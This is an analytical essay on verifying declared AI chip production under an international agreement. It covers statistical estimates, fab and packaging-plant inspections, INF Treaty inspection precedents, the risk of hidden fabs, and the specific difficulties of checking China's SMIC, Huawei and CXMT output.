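Chipmaking machines have their own customs code, 8486, so trade in them is easier to track than trade in AI chips. American companies supplied Taiwan with more than $2.3 billion of equipment in the first half of 2025, according to the International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*. Such totals cover tools for every kind of chip, so they are a poor measure of AI chip capacity, but they can help reveal undeclared expansion early. Chen reports lead times of at least seven to nine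 months for packaging tools, so plants must order them well before expanding. If a state declared no planned expansion while toolmakers were filling large orders for it, the verification body would have most of a year to ask why. A buyer could hide an expansion by ordering through another country or stockpiling tools early.

Laboratories that take chips apart produce the most detailed evidence. TechInsights, for example, found the TSMC die in Huawei's processor. These laboratories can often identify the memory supplier too, but they can't tell from one chip how many others exist.

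Serial numbers can fill part of that gap. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the numbers on captured tanks. For August 1942 they calculated 327 tanks, conventional intelligence gave 1,550, and German records later showed 342. If a factory numbers its items in order from 1, and the highest number in a random sample of $k$ items is $m$, the total is about

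$$N \approx m\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right) - 1$$

A fab could number its production lots in the same way, usually with 25 wafers in each. If a laboratory read the electronic IDs of 20 chips and the highest lot number was 950, the fab had probably started about 1,000 lots, or 25,000 wafers, with an error of roughly 5%. That would be more precise than any estimate from company accounts. A fab could defeat the method by numbering its lots at random, so the body should collect chips before anyone knows it is looking. A state could also keep chips off the market if it wanted to hide them.

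Satellite images show when a company starts a building and roughly how much floor space the building has, but not what is inside. In July 2026 TSMC's second Arizona fab was still waiting for its equipment, so an image might have shown a finished building that couldn't yet make wafers. Images are hard for the declaring state to falsify, although the governments that license satellite companies can restrict what they sell. Images are most useful for checking the dates of declared construction.

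A fab's electricity meter is very accurate, but it is hard to estimate wafer output from electricity use. Air filters and cooling systems run day and night, however many wafers the plant is processing. If 60% of a plant's demand is fixed, a plant that declares 40,000 wafers a month and makes 44,000 uses only about 4% more power than its declaration implies. A hot month could raise power use by as much. The owner could also install its own generators, whose output the utility's meter would not record, and in many countries the state runs the utility that reads the meter.

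These methods work much better for data centres, because most of their electricity goes into the chips. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), the large sites that Epoch AI tracks held 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power in July 2026 and 44% by September. Tracking these sites is a useful check on chip inventories, and so indirectly on production.

### What size of false declaration would show

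Suppose a verification body questions a declaration only when it falls below the bottom of an outside estimate's 90% range. The body would then wrongly question an honest state about one time in twenty. A state that understated its output by half the width of the range would have an even chance of going unquestioned, and one that understated it by the full width would have about a 5% chance. The CoWoS row below treats the spread between sources as a 90% range, which is a generous assumption about the estimate's precision.

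| Outside estimate | Range | Even chance of detection | 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 3 nm wafers, fourth quarter of 2025 | 364,000 to 471,000 | 13% hidden | 27% hidden |
| H100s and H200s, third quarter of 2024 | 676,000 to 930,000 | 16% hidden | 32% hidden |
| CoWoS wafers a month, end of 2026 | 90,000 to 130,000 | 18% hidden | 36% hidden |
| TPU v5e, third quarter of 2024 | 216,000 to 535,000 | 45% hidden | 89% hidden |

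Hiding 13% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers for one quarter would give the state about 50,000 wafers, enough for 9 million H100-equivalents of Rubin chips if it could also obtain the memory and packaging. Outside estimates can expose a state that declares only half its output, but not one that leaves out a tenth.

Wafer estimates based on revenue are better at detecting changes in output than at measuring its level. If Epoch AI's price is too low by the same amount every quarter, its wafer counts will be too high every quarter, but the growth between them will be about right. TSMC's 3 nm revenue rose 21% in the last quarter of 2025. If TSMC had declared only 5% more wafers, it would have needed to show that it had raised prices by about 15%. A state that had understated its output by a constant share since the first report would pass this test, which is another reason to check the opening declaration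 especially carefully.

### When the sources share a source

Combining several estimates should reduce the error, but only if the estimates are independent. If $n$ estimates each have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, the standard deviation of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging five independent estimates, each with an error of 10%, reduces the error to 4.5%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average has an error of 8.2%, so the four extra estimates add very little.

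Chip estimates are probably closer to the second case. Epoch AI says it relies significantly on analysts' public research and that its work is no substitute for their private research. Its CoWoS figures come from SemiWiki, TrendForce and DigiTimes, which may get their information from the same suppliers. Goldman Sachs estimated the 2025 HBM market at $36 billion, close to Micron's $35 billion, but Goldman's analysts had access to Micron's statements.

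The smuggling estimates have the same problem. Epoch AI says its estimate is somewhat higher than those of CNAS, a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk, though each lies within the others' ranges. Epoch AI's evidence on diverted chips comes mainly from indictments and journalism available to all three.

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a more informative comparison, between the components needed for estimated chip sales and estimates of component supply. The sales estimates start from chip designers' revenue and the wafer estimates from TSMC's, so an error in one needn't appear in the other. If the designers seemed to have used more CoWoS wafers than TSMC could process, at least one estimate would have to be wrong.

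Using these data for enforcement could also make them worse. TSMC publishes revenue by node voluntarily, and Huang voluntarily announced how many chips Nvidia had shipped, so companies could stop releasing such figures. ASML announced in January 2025 that it would stop publishing quarterly orders from 2026, because the figure fluctuated too much to be a good guide to its business. A chipmaker whose accounts had led to an inspection would have a stronger reason to merge its 3 nm and 5 nm figures into one. Suppliers might stop talking to reporters, and a state might give reporters false numbers.

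An agreement could require listed companies to keep publishing whatever they published in the year before it took effect. The verification body should also save a copy of the old data at the start and buy analysts' private reports. It should not disclose which published figure prompted a question.

### An order of checks

An analyst who receives a declaration should start with the checks that depend least on other people's estimates. Suppose Taiwan had declared 340,000 3 nm wafers and 190,000 CoWoS wafers for the last quarter of 2025.

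1. **Write down a range for each figure before opening the declaration.** Otherwise it is tempting to choose the wafer price that makes the numbers agree.
2. **Check the declaration against itself**, using the balances of wafers, dies, memory and packages.
3. **Divide revenue by declared output.** $8.01 billion over 340,000 wafers is about $23,600 each, above the top of Epoch AI's price range, so this figure needs an explanation.
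4. **Compare output with the number of scanners.** A declaration above the ceiling would suggest that the fab has scanners missing from the register. 340,000 wafers is far below it, which proves little.
5. **Compare declared shipments with the importing countries' customs records**, over at least a full quarter.
6. **Compare changes since the last report** with changes in revenue, tool deliveries and electricity use.
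7. **Look at analysts' estimates last**, and count those that trace back to one supplier as a single estimate. Epoch AI's year-end figures imply about 200,000 CoWoS wafers for the quarter, so 190,000 is unremarkable.
8. **Put the remaining discrepancies to the operator**, starting with any that two unrelated sources support.

In this example, TSMC would need to explain only the wafer price. It might produce invoices showing that a customer had paid extra to reserve capacity. If the invoices instead showed an average price of $20,000 per wafer, about 60,000 wafers would be missing from the declaration, and the next step would be to send inspectors to the fab.

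## Inspecting declared plants and looking for undeclared ones

Inspectors who went to a fab to look for 60,000 missing wafers would arrive too late to see them, because finished wafers soon leave for packaging. They would still find the scanners that printed the wafers, the production records, the scrap and about three months' worth of newer wafers on the line. Scher and Thiergart suggest combining inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and stock audits. The physical checks each test a different part of the declaration:

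| Check | What it shows | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Count the main tools and read their serial numbers | Whether the tool register is complete, and the ceiling on output | The layout of the tools gives hints about the process |
| Trace boxes of wafers on the line | Whether the plant is making wafers it hasn't declared | Nobody can open a box in the open clean room |
| Search the production software | When each wafer started, which product it is and where it went | The same software holds the recipes, and the operator controls it |
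| Count and test the scrap | Whether the declared yield is true | Inspectors need the designer's test program |
| Read serial numbers and electronic IDs | Whether finished chips match the shipping reports | The manufacturer writes the numbers |
| Compare sample chips with the declared design | What the plant makes and how powerful it is | Design files are secret, and a sample says nothing about quantity |

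### Inside the plants

A speck of dust can ruin a die, so visitors to a fab wear full-body suits and leave ordinary paper outside. Wafers travel along overhead tracks in sealed boxes of 25. An inspector on the floor therefore sees machines and boxes but hardly any wafers.

The fab's production software records what is in each box and which steps it has been through. Inspectors could pick boxes from the track and look them up, which would expose wafers missing from the records. They could also pick entries from the records and ask to see the boxes, which would expose wafers that had left the building. The hypothetical plant described earlier had 41,400 wafers in progress, or about 1,660 boxes. If one box in twenty were missing from the records, checking 59 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. To protect its recipes, the operator could provide a terminal that displays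 only the product, start date and current step.

A wafer spends about three months in the fab, so inspectors who came every month would have about three chances to find each undeclared wafer. But an operator with two hours' notice, as at an enrichment plant, could load 83 boxes of undeclared wafers into a van or two. Inspectors faced a similar problem under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. The treaty's inspection protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists, let inspectors guard a site's exits during a visit and search any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. At a fab, they would have to start guarding the exits when they announced the visit.

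Under the protocol, the host's escort also took photographs at the inspectors' request, using an instant camera that produced two prints, one for each side. An instant camera stores no files, so a fab could agree to the same rule and check each print before it left the building.

An operator could also record AI wafers as phone wafers, and the boxes would still match the records. Inspectors would have to look at the wafers themselves, in a small enclosed chamber that keeps out dust. An accelerator's dies have about eight times the area of a phone processor's, so the difference would be obvious on a nearly finished wafer. To learn what a die can do, a few experts from each country could review its design and check that randomly chosen chips match it, as Scher and Thiergart propose for chips with built-in controls. A laboratory could instead estimate a chip's performance by taking it apart,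 so the designer wouldn't have to hand over its files (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

An HBM line is harder to track by box, because the plant saws up the wafers and builds each stack from separate dies. Inspectors would count stacks and base dies. They would also cut open a few stacks to check the number of layers, since declaring sixteen-layer stacks as twelve-layer ones would hide a quarter of the memory.

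A packaging plant is the easiest of the three to inspect. Its dust rules are looser than a fab's, and every product ends up as a numbered package that goes through a test machine. Inspectors could choose trays of finished chips, read their IDs and compare them with the shipping list, then count the rejects. They could even work there permanently, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, according to Scher.

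Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, would station auditors in chip factories to make sure new chips go to monitored sites. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that at least 98.5% of China's chips would end up in such sites. Based on China's stock at the end of 2025, the other 1.5% would be about 30,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three data centres of the smallest size that satellites reliably detect.

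### Thirteen years at the gate

The INF Treaty also let each country station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. From July 1988, up to 30 Americans lived at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, and up to 30 Soviets at Magna, Utah. They could watch the gates day and night and patrol the fence for up to 13 years, but could not enter the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

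Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the permitted SS-25. The two had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. But the second stage was 2.87 m long in the SS-20 and 3.07 m in the SS-25, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine, CargoScan, to measure it through the canister. They could also open eight canisters a year to look inside. If one canister in ten had held a banned missile, opening eight at random would have given them a 57% chance of finding one.

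The system worked because missiles are large and heavy. The plant had one gate for large shipments and at most two other exits, which had sensors. Any vehicle too small or too light to hold a missile could leave without further checks.

No such rule would work for chips. The processor dies for 4,000 B300s, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, would fit in eight boxes of wafers, which one person could load into a van. Gate inspectors would have to search almost everything that left the site, including employees' bags. They would also have to count the chips, because an AI chip is usually legal if the plant has declared it, whereas a single SS-20 at the Votkinsk gate would have been a violation.

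Scher and colleagues cite the missile gates as a precedent but concede that chips are harder to monitor, because nobody can tell what a chip does by looking at its exterior. They also argue that an expert can easily tell AI chips from phone chips, partly by the AI chips' large high-bandwidth memory. Gate checks could therefore work at a packaging plant, where an X-ray of a finished package should show the memory stacks beside the processor. The difficulty they concede applies at a fab, where inspectors would have to open boxes of wafers in a clean chamber. A fab that finishes 100,000 wafers a month ships about 130 boxes a day, so inspectors could open a sample.

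Gate monitoring produces a continuous count that doesn't depend on the operator's records, and it reveals almost nothing about the process. But inspectors at the gate can't see tools, scrap or wafers in progress, so they can't judge how fast a state could build up its stock after leaving the agreement. They would also miss chips that never leave the site, such as those in a data centre there. Visits inside the plant cover these gaps, but inspectors see it only on the days they come.

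Staffing matters too, since 30 resident inspectors at each of 30 plants would be 900 people. It would be sensible to station inspectors permanently at the large packaging plants and make frequent unannounced visits to fabs and memory plants.

INF gate monitoring ended on 31 May 2001, as the Arms Control Association had announced in *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. An American team stayed at Votkinsk under START, a later treaty on long-range missiles. The association said Russia had not used its own START right to monitor an American plant.

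### Could a state hide a whole fab?

Scher and Thiergart think that a state would find it very difficult to build a chip supply chain in secret. Because so few companies make the critical equipment, tracking it could probably prevent covert production for years. Koopmanschap and Barten, as noted earlier, also rule out secret fabs for leading AI chips today. A secret fab would leave several kinds of evidence:

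- **The building.** Satellites can spot a large construction site, but not always its purpose. Scher and Thiergart warn that images may not distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings, and fabs probably pose a similar problem. Geophysical surveys can detect digging underground, but not what the space is for.
- **Power and water.** A large fab can draw 100 MW or more and uses millions of litres of purified water a day. A factory making display panels or older chips also needs a lot of both, so a state would do better to disguise an advanced fab as an ordinary one than to try to hide it completely.
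- **Gases and chemicals.** Fabs buy toxic and highly purified gases that few other industries use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. The light-sensitive coatings for EUV scanners are a better clue, because few companies make them and only advanced fabs need them.
- **Tools.** An EUV scanner missing from the tool register would be the clearest sign.
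- **Staff.** Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication. That looks too low for fabrication alone, since TSMC employs tens of thousands of people, but a larger workforce would also be harder to keep quiet.

Staff may be the best source on a plant that inspectors don't know about. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers money, anonymity and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A worker at a closed military site would face much greater risks than a bank employee, so asylum would probably matter more than money.

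Secret fabs are least plausible at the leading edge. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that controls on fabs will weaken as dangerous AI needs less computing power, but they aren't very worried, because they expect the search for hidden data centres to fail earlier. A fab would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre a violator needed.

The comparison of sizes leaves out how many data centres one fab can supply. By the earlier estimates, a line finishing 100 wafers a month at 12 nm could make about 6,400 H100-equivalents a year, enough to fill 400 clusters at the MIRI draft's limit of 16. A hidden fab can also keep replacing the chips in hidden data centres, which would otherwise become obsolete. Finding one small fab could therefore matter more than finding many small data centres. Scher and Thiergart also worry that highly capable AI could help a state develop ways to make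 chips without the equipment that an agreement tracks.

### Hidden packaging lines and undeclared wafers

A packaging line is much easier to hide than a fab. Making 10,000 H100-equivalents of B300s a year would take only about 360 packaging wafers. At the speeds assumed earlier, one bonder could place all the dies and memory stacks in about nine days. The line would also need interposers and test machines, but it could fit in a workshop that would not stand out in satellite images.

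The owner of a secret packaging line would still need at least 8,000 good processor dies and 32,000 memory stacks. These could come from a stockpile built before the agreement, a secret fab or declared plants. Parts can leave a declared plant under a false customer name, as in Huawei's alleged purchases from TSMC. Inspectors looking for a secret packaging line should therefore start with the dies and memory that left declared plants and find out which packager received them.

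A secret stacking line would be moderately hard to hide. One bonder would need about three months to build the 32,000 stacks, and the line would need memory dies with holes already etched through them. Those dies would have to come from a DRAM fab, which is as hard to hide as a logic fab.

An operator could cheat inside a declared plant without a new building and perhaps without new tools. Fabs run day and night, so the operator would use spare capacity rather than add a shift. The hypothetical plant could start 20,000 wafers a month but started only 16,000 in April. The unused capacity of 4,000 wafers would be enough for about 83,000 chips a month, if the owner could also find memory and packaging for them. A packaging plant may be idle at night, so inspectors there could compare staff rosters and door records with the declared output.

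The operator could also add undeclared machines, which is probably the most likely form of cheating because it needs the fewest new people and purchases. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) points out that Chinese companies can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab. Inspectors should therefore check warehouses and neighbouring buildings as well as the production line.

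### What to do first about a mismatch

One dispute over a check at the INF gates is well documented. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that in early 1990 Soviet officials objected to how CargoScan operated, including its magnetic-tape storage and X-ray safety. On 1 March a railcar with a missile left the plant. The Americans measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building at the gate, under constant American watch, while their governments discussed the dispute.

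On 9 March the Soviets announced that they were taking the railcar away. The American commander formally objected, asked for photographs and had the canister opened. Two more railcars left that day without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and the two governments sent experts to Votkinsk for five days. They agreed on technical changes, and by the end of March CargoScan was working.

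Chip inspectors would also secure the evidence before arguing about it. With 60,000 3 nm wafers in question, they should read the scanner counters, seal the scrap store and have the fab publish a fingerprint of its production records before they explain what they suspect. The counters come first because they keep changing. If the missing wafers were N3E, they would have needed about 1.14 million exposures. If the counter totals are too low to include those exposures, the more likely explanation is that customers paid more per wafer. If the totals are high enough, inspectors should trace the wafers through shipping records to the plants that packaged them.

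Meanwhile, the fab should set aside a few suspect boxes under seal and keep the rest of the line running. At $20,000 a wafer, a box of 25 is worth about $500,000, so the fab could afford a hold on ten boxes but not on a month's output. The operator should get a short deadline to explain. Under the INF protocol, any question the host couldn't settle during an inspection went into the report with the host's explanation and photographs, and both sides signed it.

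If the records point to an undeclared site, inspectors would need a right to go there. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection at any site in another member state, and the host can't refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. One reason may be that a demand amounts to a public accusation, so an agreement on chips should let inspectors ask for access quietly before any state makes a formal demand.

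The MIRI draft's final remedy is to stop AI chip production at a plant until tracking is acceptable again. Inspectors could check a complete shutdown from outside. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists satellite images and electricity monitoring as ways to verify one. If the plant kept making other chips, such as phone chips, inspectors would have to keep checking wafers inside.

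## Verifying declarations from China's state-backed chipmakers

Inspectors with a right of entry could count scanners, trace wafers and test scrap in China as they would elsewhere, but they would have much less outside evidence for deciding which plants to visit and which figures to doubt. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even so, China would be one of an agreement's two leading members, and American officials would probably judge the whole verification system by how well it worked there.

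### The supply chain in late 2026

SMIC makes most of China's advanced logic chips. It uses 7 nm-class processes, called N+2 and N+3, without EUV scanners. Huawei's current Ascend 950 chips use N+3, which has about half the transistor density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin.

Estimates of how many such wafers China can make differ widely. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis published a figure it called conservative. Five months later, Nikkei's sources gave a much lower one, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Tom's Hardware compared Nikkei's figure with an estimate by the bank UBS. *华为43%，寒武11%*, a column on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, gives a target for the end of 2026.

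| Estimate | What it covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei, February 2026 | All of China, 7 nm and perhaps 5 nm | Under 20,000, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years |
| UBS, early 2026 | All of China, 22/28 nm and below | 30,000 to 50,000 |
| TMTPost, July 2026 | SMIC's N+2 line | Target of 70,000 at the end of 2026 |

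The UBS range includes several older processes, so it fits Nikkei's figure better than SemiAnalysis's. Part of the gap between those two figures may exist because Nikkei describes output and SemiAnalysis describes capacity.

SMIC publishes capacity only for the whole company. In the second quarter of 2026 it could process 1.1 million wafers a month, counted as if all were 200 mm wide, according to TrendForce. A 300 mm wafer counts as 2.25 of these, and the 7 nm lines make up somewhere between 4% and 12% of the total. SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity that quarter, and plans to stay near 95% and keep the rest for research. If its advanced lines are equally full, SMIC could hide few extra wafers in spare capacity, and to hide more it would have to record AI wafers as something else.

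TMTPost's columnist says that Huawei has 43% of the N+2 line, or 15,000 wafers a month, and that Cambricon, another AI chip designer, has 9% to 11%, or 3,000 to 4,000. These numbers don't fit the column's own total of 70,000, of which 15,000 is only 21%. They fit a total of about 35,000, which may be the line's current capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes a much longer queue for capacity.

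SMIC's rival Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, can reportedly make 7 nm-class chips too and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. However, James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, called SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry in August.

Three more plants may serve Huawei alone. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that their combined output could exceed that of SMIC's similar lines, and that their ownership was unclear. Huawei denied having plans for its own plants, according to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*. SemiAnalysis believes that Huawei owns and operates such fabs, and estimates that it has bought over $9 billion of chipmaking tools. Under the host rule proposed earlier, China would declare these plants whoever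 owned them. The rule that adds up each owner's output would not work if the owners were unknown, so the national total for uninspected plants would matter more in China than elsewhere.

CXMT is China's largest DRAM maker. Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will raise its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that XMC, a smaller company, makes a tenth as much. CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's B300, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

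Because growth is so steep, the date of each figure matters a great deal. Epoch AI treats the 30,000 figure as a year-end rate and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend chip. Those two assumptions cut its estimate of what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2026 by a factor of four.

China's main packaging companies are JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. There is no widely cited outside estimate of their AI packaging capacity comparable to the CoWoS estimates. SemiAnalysis reports that JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity to drill and stack CXMT's memory wafers, work that the Korean and American memory makers do themselves. A Chinese HBM stack may therefore pass through two companies, and both would have to declare it. Sales of bonding machines may indicate expansion. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonders, rose from about 27% in the first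 half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter, though Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal.

### Why outside evidence is thinner

TSMC's revenue from each node gave a useful check on its wafer count, but SMIC no longer publishes this breakdown. According to DIGITIMES, SMIC stopped disclosing the revenue share of its FinFET processes, which use non-planar transistors, in 2020, and stopped reporting revenue by node in the first quarter of 2022. It still divides revenue by application, but has no separate category for AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the shares were 44% for consumer electronics, 17% for smartphones, 17% for industrial and car chips, 16% for computers and tablets, and 7% for connected devices and wearables, according to Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026).

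These shares still give a rough upper limit on SMIC's 7 nm output. SMIC's revenue that quarter was about $3 billion. If all its 7 nm wafers went into phones, computers and connected devices, they brought in at most $1.2 billion. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, that is 120,000 wafers, or 40,000 a month. SemiAnalysis's figure of 60,000 a month would exceed this limit unless SMIC charged less than about $6,700 a wafer or booked AI chips in another category, while Nikkei's figure is well below it.

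Huawei is not publicly listed, so no stock exchange requires it to publish chip sales. Cambricon is listed in Shanghai, and its 2025 annual report gives 127,673 units made and 117,436 sold. Epoch AI was able to check Cambricon's earlier figures against separate reports. One customer, widely thought to be the internet company ByteDance, accounted for 79% of Cambricon's 2024 revenue, and according to the separate reports, ByteDance bought about 20,000 of roughly 25,000 AI chips, or 80%. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 Ascend chips (US Commerce Department) to 805,000 (SemiAnalysis), though the lower figure may count only chips made entirely in China.

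Sanctions also give Huawei a reason to hide its suppliers, even if it has no wish to cheat on an AI agreement. According to MERICS, a German institute that studies China, the United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019 and in 2020 barred companies everywhere from using American technology to supply it. A supplier that Huawei named could lose its own access to American tools.

Customs records help little, because most of the trade is domestic. SMIC made 90.8% of its third-quarter sales in China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

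The most serious weakness is common control. State funds have financed SMIC and CXMT, including $2 billion for CXMT from China's third national chip fund, according to SemiAnalysis. TMTPost's columnist writes that SMIC allocates wafers according to national priorities and the interests of local-government shareholders. Huawei says its employees own it, but it depends on these companies and on the government's favour. In the earlier example, three companies that each faced a 50% chance of detection would all escape one time in eight. If one ministry wrote all three companies' books, the checks would no longer be independent, and the chance of escape could approach one in two.

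### The memory in Huawei's chips

Huawei's memory shows why a declaration would need to identify the factory as well as the design. In September 2025 Huawei announced two memory products, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, and Tom's Hardware described CXMT as its partner. By November 2026 Huawei was shipping its own HBM without a named source, and no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume, according to Downing's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Huawei now plans to disclose a design with twice the data-pin density of the HBM that Samsung and SK hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), but the design would not reveal which factory makes the stacks.

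Some of the memory in Huawei's chips may be foreign. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship chip will run largely on Samsung and SK hynix memory. Both memory makers say they comply with export rules, and SK hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

Huawei's product names don't reliably indicate what type of memory its chips use. The Ascend 950PR, which was already in mass production in early 2026, has 128 GB of custom memory. Epoch AI thinks this memory is closer to the low-power memory used in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows it too far from the processor dies to be HBM. A declaration form that covered only HBM could miss the memory for 750,000 chips, half of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's 2026 output. China should therefore declare all memory packaged with AI chips and classify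 it by physical structure.

The 950DT, a second version of the same chip, does need four stacks of real HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese memory will supply 240,000 of these chips in 2026 and smuggled memory another 80,000. The chips with Chinese memory would need 960,000 working stacks. That is hard to reconcile with Downing's report, so some of those stacks may come from elsewhere, or many of the chips may not exist yet.

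Huawei also has an older stockpile, and Epoch AI's estimate of it is a material balance made from outside. Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which makes 10.4 million. Huawei then built about 300,000 of the 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of the 910C, with eight. If 80% of packages worked, those chips used

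$$\frac{300{,}000 \times 4 + 610{,}000 \times 8}{0.8} = 7.6 \text{ million stacks}$$

The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. This estimate assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks. At 70%, 1.5 million would remain, and at 90%, 4.1 million would, a change of almost half in either direction.

China's declaration would have to replace each of these assumptions with a figure that inspectors could test:

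| What China would declare | How inspectors could test it |
|---|---|
| Which plant made the memory dies in each lot of stacks | Open sample chips and compare their dies with reference dies from CXMT, XMC and the Korean companies |
| Which plant drilled and stacked them | Count base dies, bonders and rejects at that plant |
| Stacks made, shipped and scrapped each month | Compare the memory plant's figures with the packager's receipts |
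| Stacks in store on the first day, including foreign ones | Count and seal them, then compare with Samsung's shipping records |
| Packages assembled, by chip model | Read the serial numbers of finished chips and count failed packages |

Opening chips would be a good way to check for foreign memory. If a quarter of the 950DTs contained it, as Epoch AI's split implies, eleven chips picked at random would have a 96% chance of including at least one that did. Inspectors would have to pick from the whole stock, because Huawei could otherwise offer them a batch built only with Chinese memory stacks.

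The opening stock of high-bandwidth memory is the hardest item to declare honestly, because an accurate count would amount to admitting that someone broke American export law, and it could identify the sellers. The verification body needs to know how many stacks exist, but not who sold them. A one-time amnesty for stocks declared by a fixed date would remove much of the reason to hide them, although the United States would have to give up prosecutions it might want to bring.

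### Scanners and teardowns

A count of DUV scanners sets only a loose limit on Chinese output. SemiAnalysis says ASML's NXT:1980 immersion scanners can make 7 nm-class chips and Chinese companies can legally buy them, even for some SMIC sites. By the earlier calculation, 60,000 wafers a month would take 13 to 20 immersion scanners in theory, or 30 to 50 at the productivity TSMC's EUV fleet seems to achieve. ASML sold 38 immersion scanners worldwide in one quarter of 2025. Chinese fabs already own many for making older chips, so import records alone could not rule out even the highest estimate of 7 nm capacity.

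Inspectors would depend on the exposure counters and warehouse searches described earlier. The searches matter especially in China, where companies stockpiled years' worth of tools. SemiAnalysis reports that they bought from Japanese and Dutch suppliers in the months before those countries matched new American rules.

Chinese-made scanners add to the uncertainty. SMEE, the Chinese lithography company, says its dry DUV machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on domestic production lines and run over 92% of the time, according to Ma. Dry scanners print the coarser layers, so each one frees an immersion scanner for finer work. If SMEE counts every pass through a machine as a wafer, a single machine could process 10 million in only about six years, assuming 200 wafers an hour. If it counts finished wafers, the fleet must be far larger. SMEE's delivery records, which China would have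 to declare, would show how many machines there are.

Teardowns can show where a chip came from. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of Huawei's phone processor identified SMIC's N+3 process. An earlier teardown found TSMC dies and Korean memory in the Ascend 910C. Laboratories can buy Huawei phones in Chinese shops, but an Ascend usually goes straight into a data centre, so an agreement should let inspectors take a few Ascends from the chip inventory for teardown.

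### Two estimates of Ascend output

Epoch AI bases its estimate for 2026 on components, mainly memory. The last column below adds the SMIC wafers needed, assuming that half the dies and 80% of the packages work.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | Dies in each chip | Wafers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Not HBM, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 | Two of about 400 mm² | 26,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | Two of about 665 mm² | 27,000 |
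| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | Two of about 400 mm² | 8,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | Two of about 400 mm² | 3,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | | 64,000 |

The total is about 5,400 wafers a month, or fewer if Huawei still has some dies from TSMC. That is 9% of SemiAnalysis's figure for SMIC's 2026 capacity and at least 27% of Nikkei's. Logic capacity would not limit Huawei in either case, which supports Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis's view that HBM is the bottleneck. Liang and Li call SMIC's 7 nm capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. That capacity could limit Huawei if yields are much worse than assumed. If only a fifth of the dies worked, Huawei would need about 13,400 wafers a month, two-thirds of Nikkei's figure, and more than a dozen other companies would compete for the rest.

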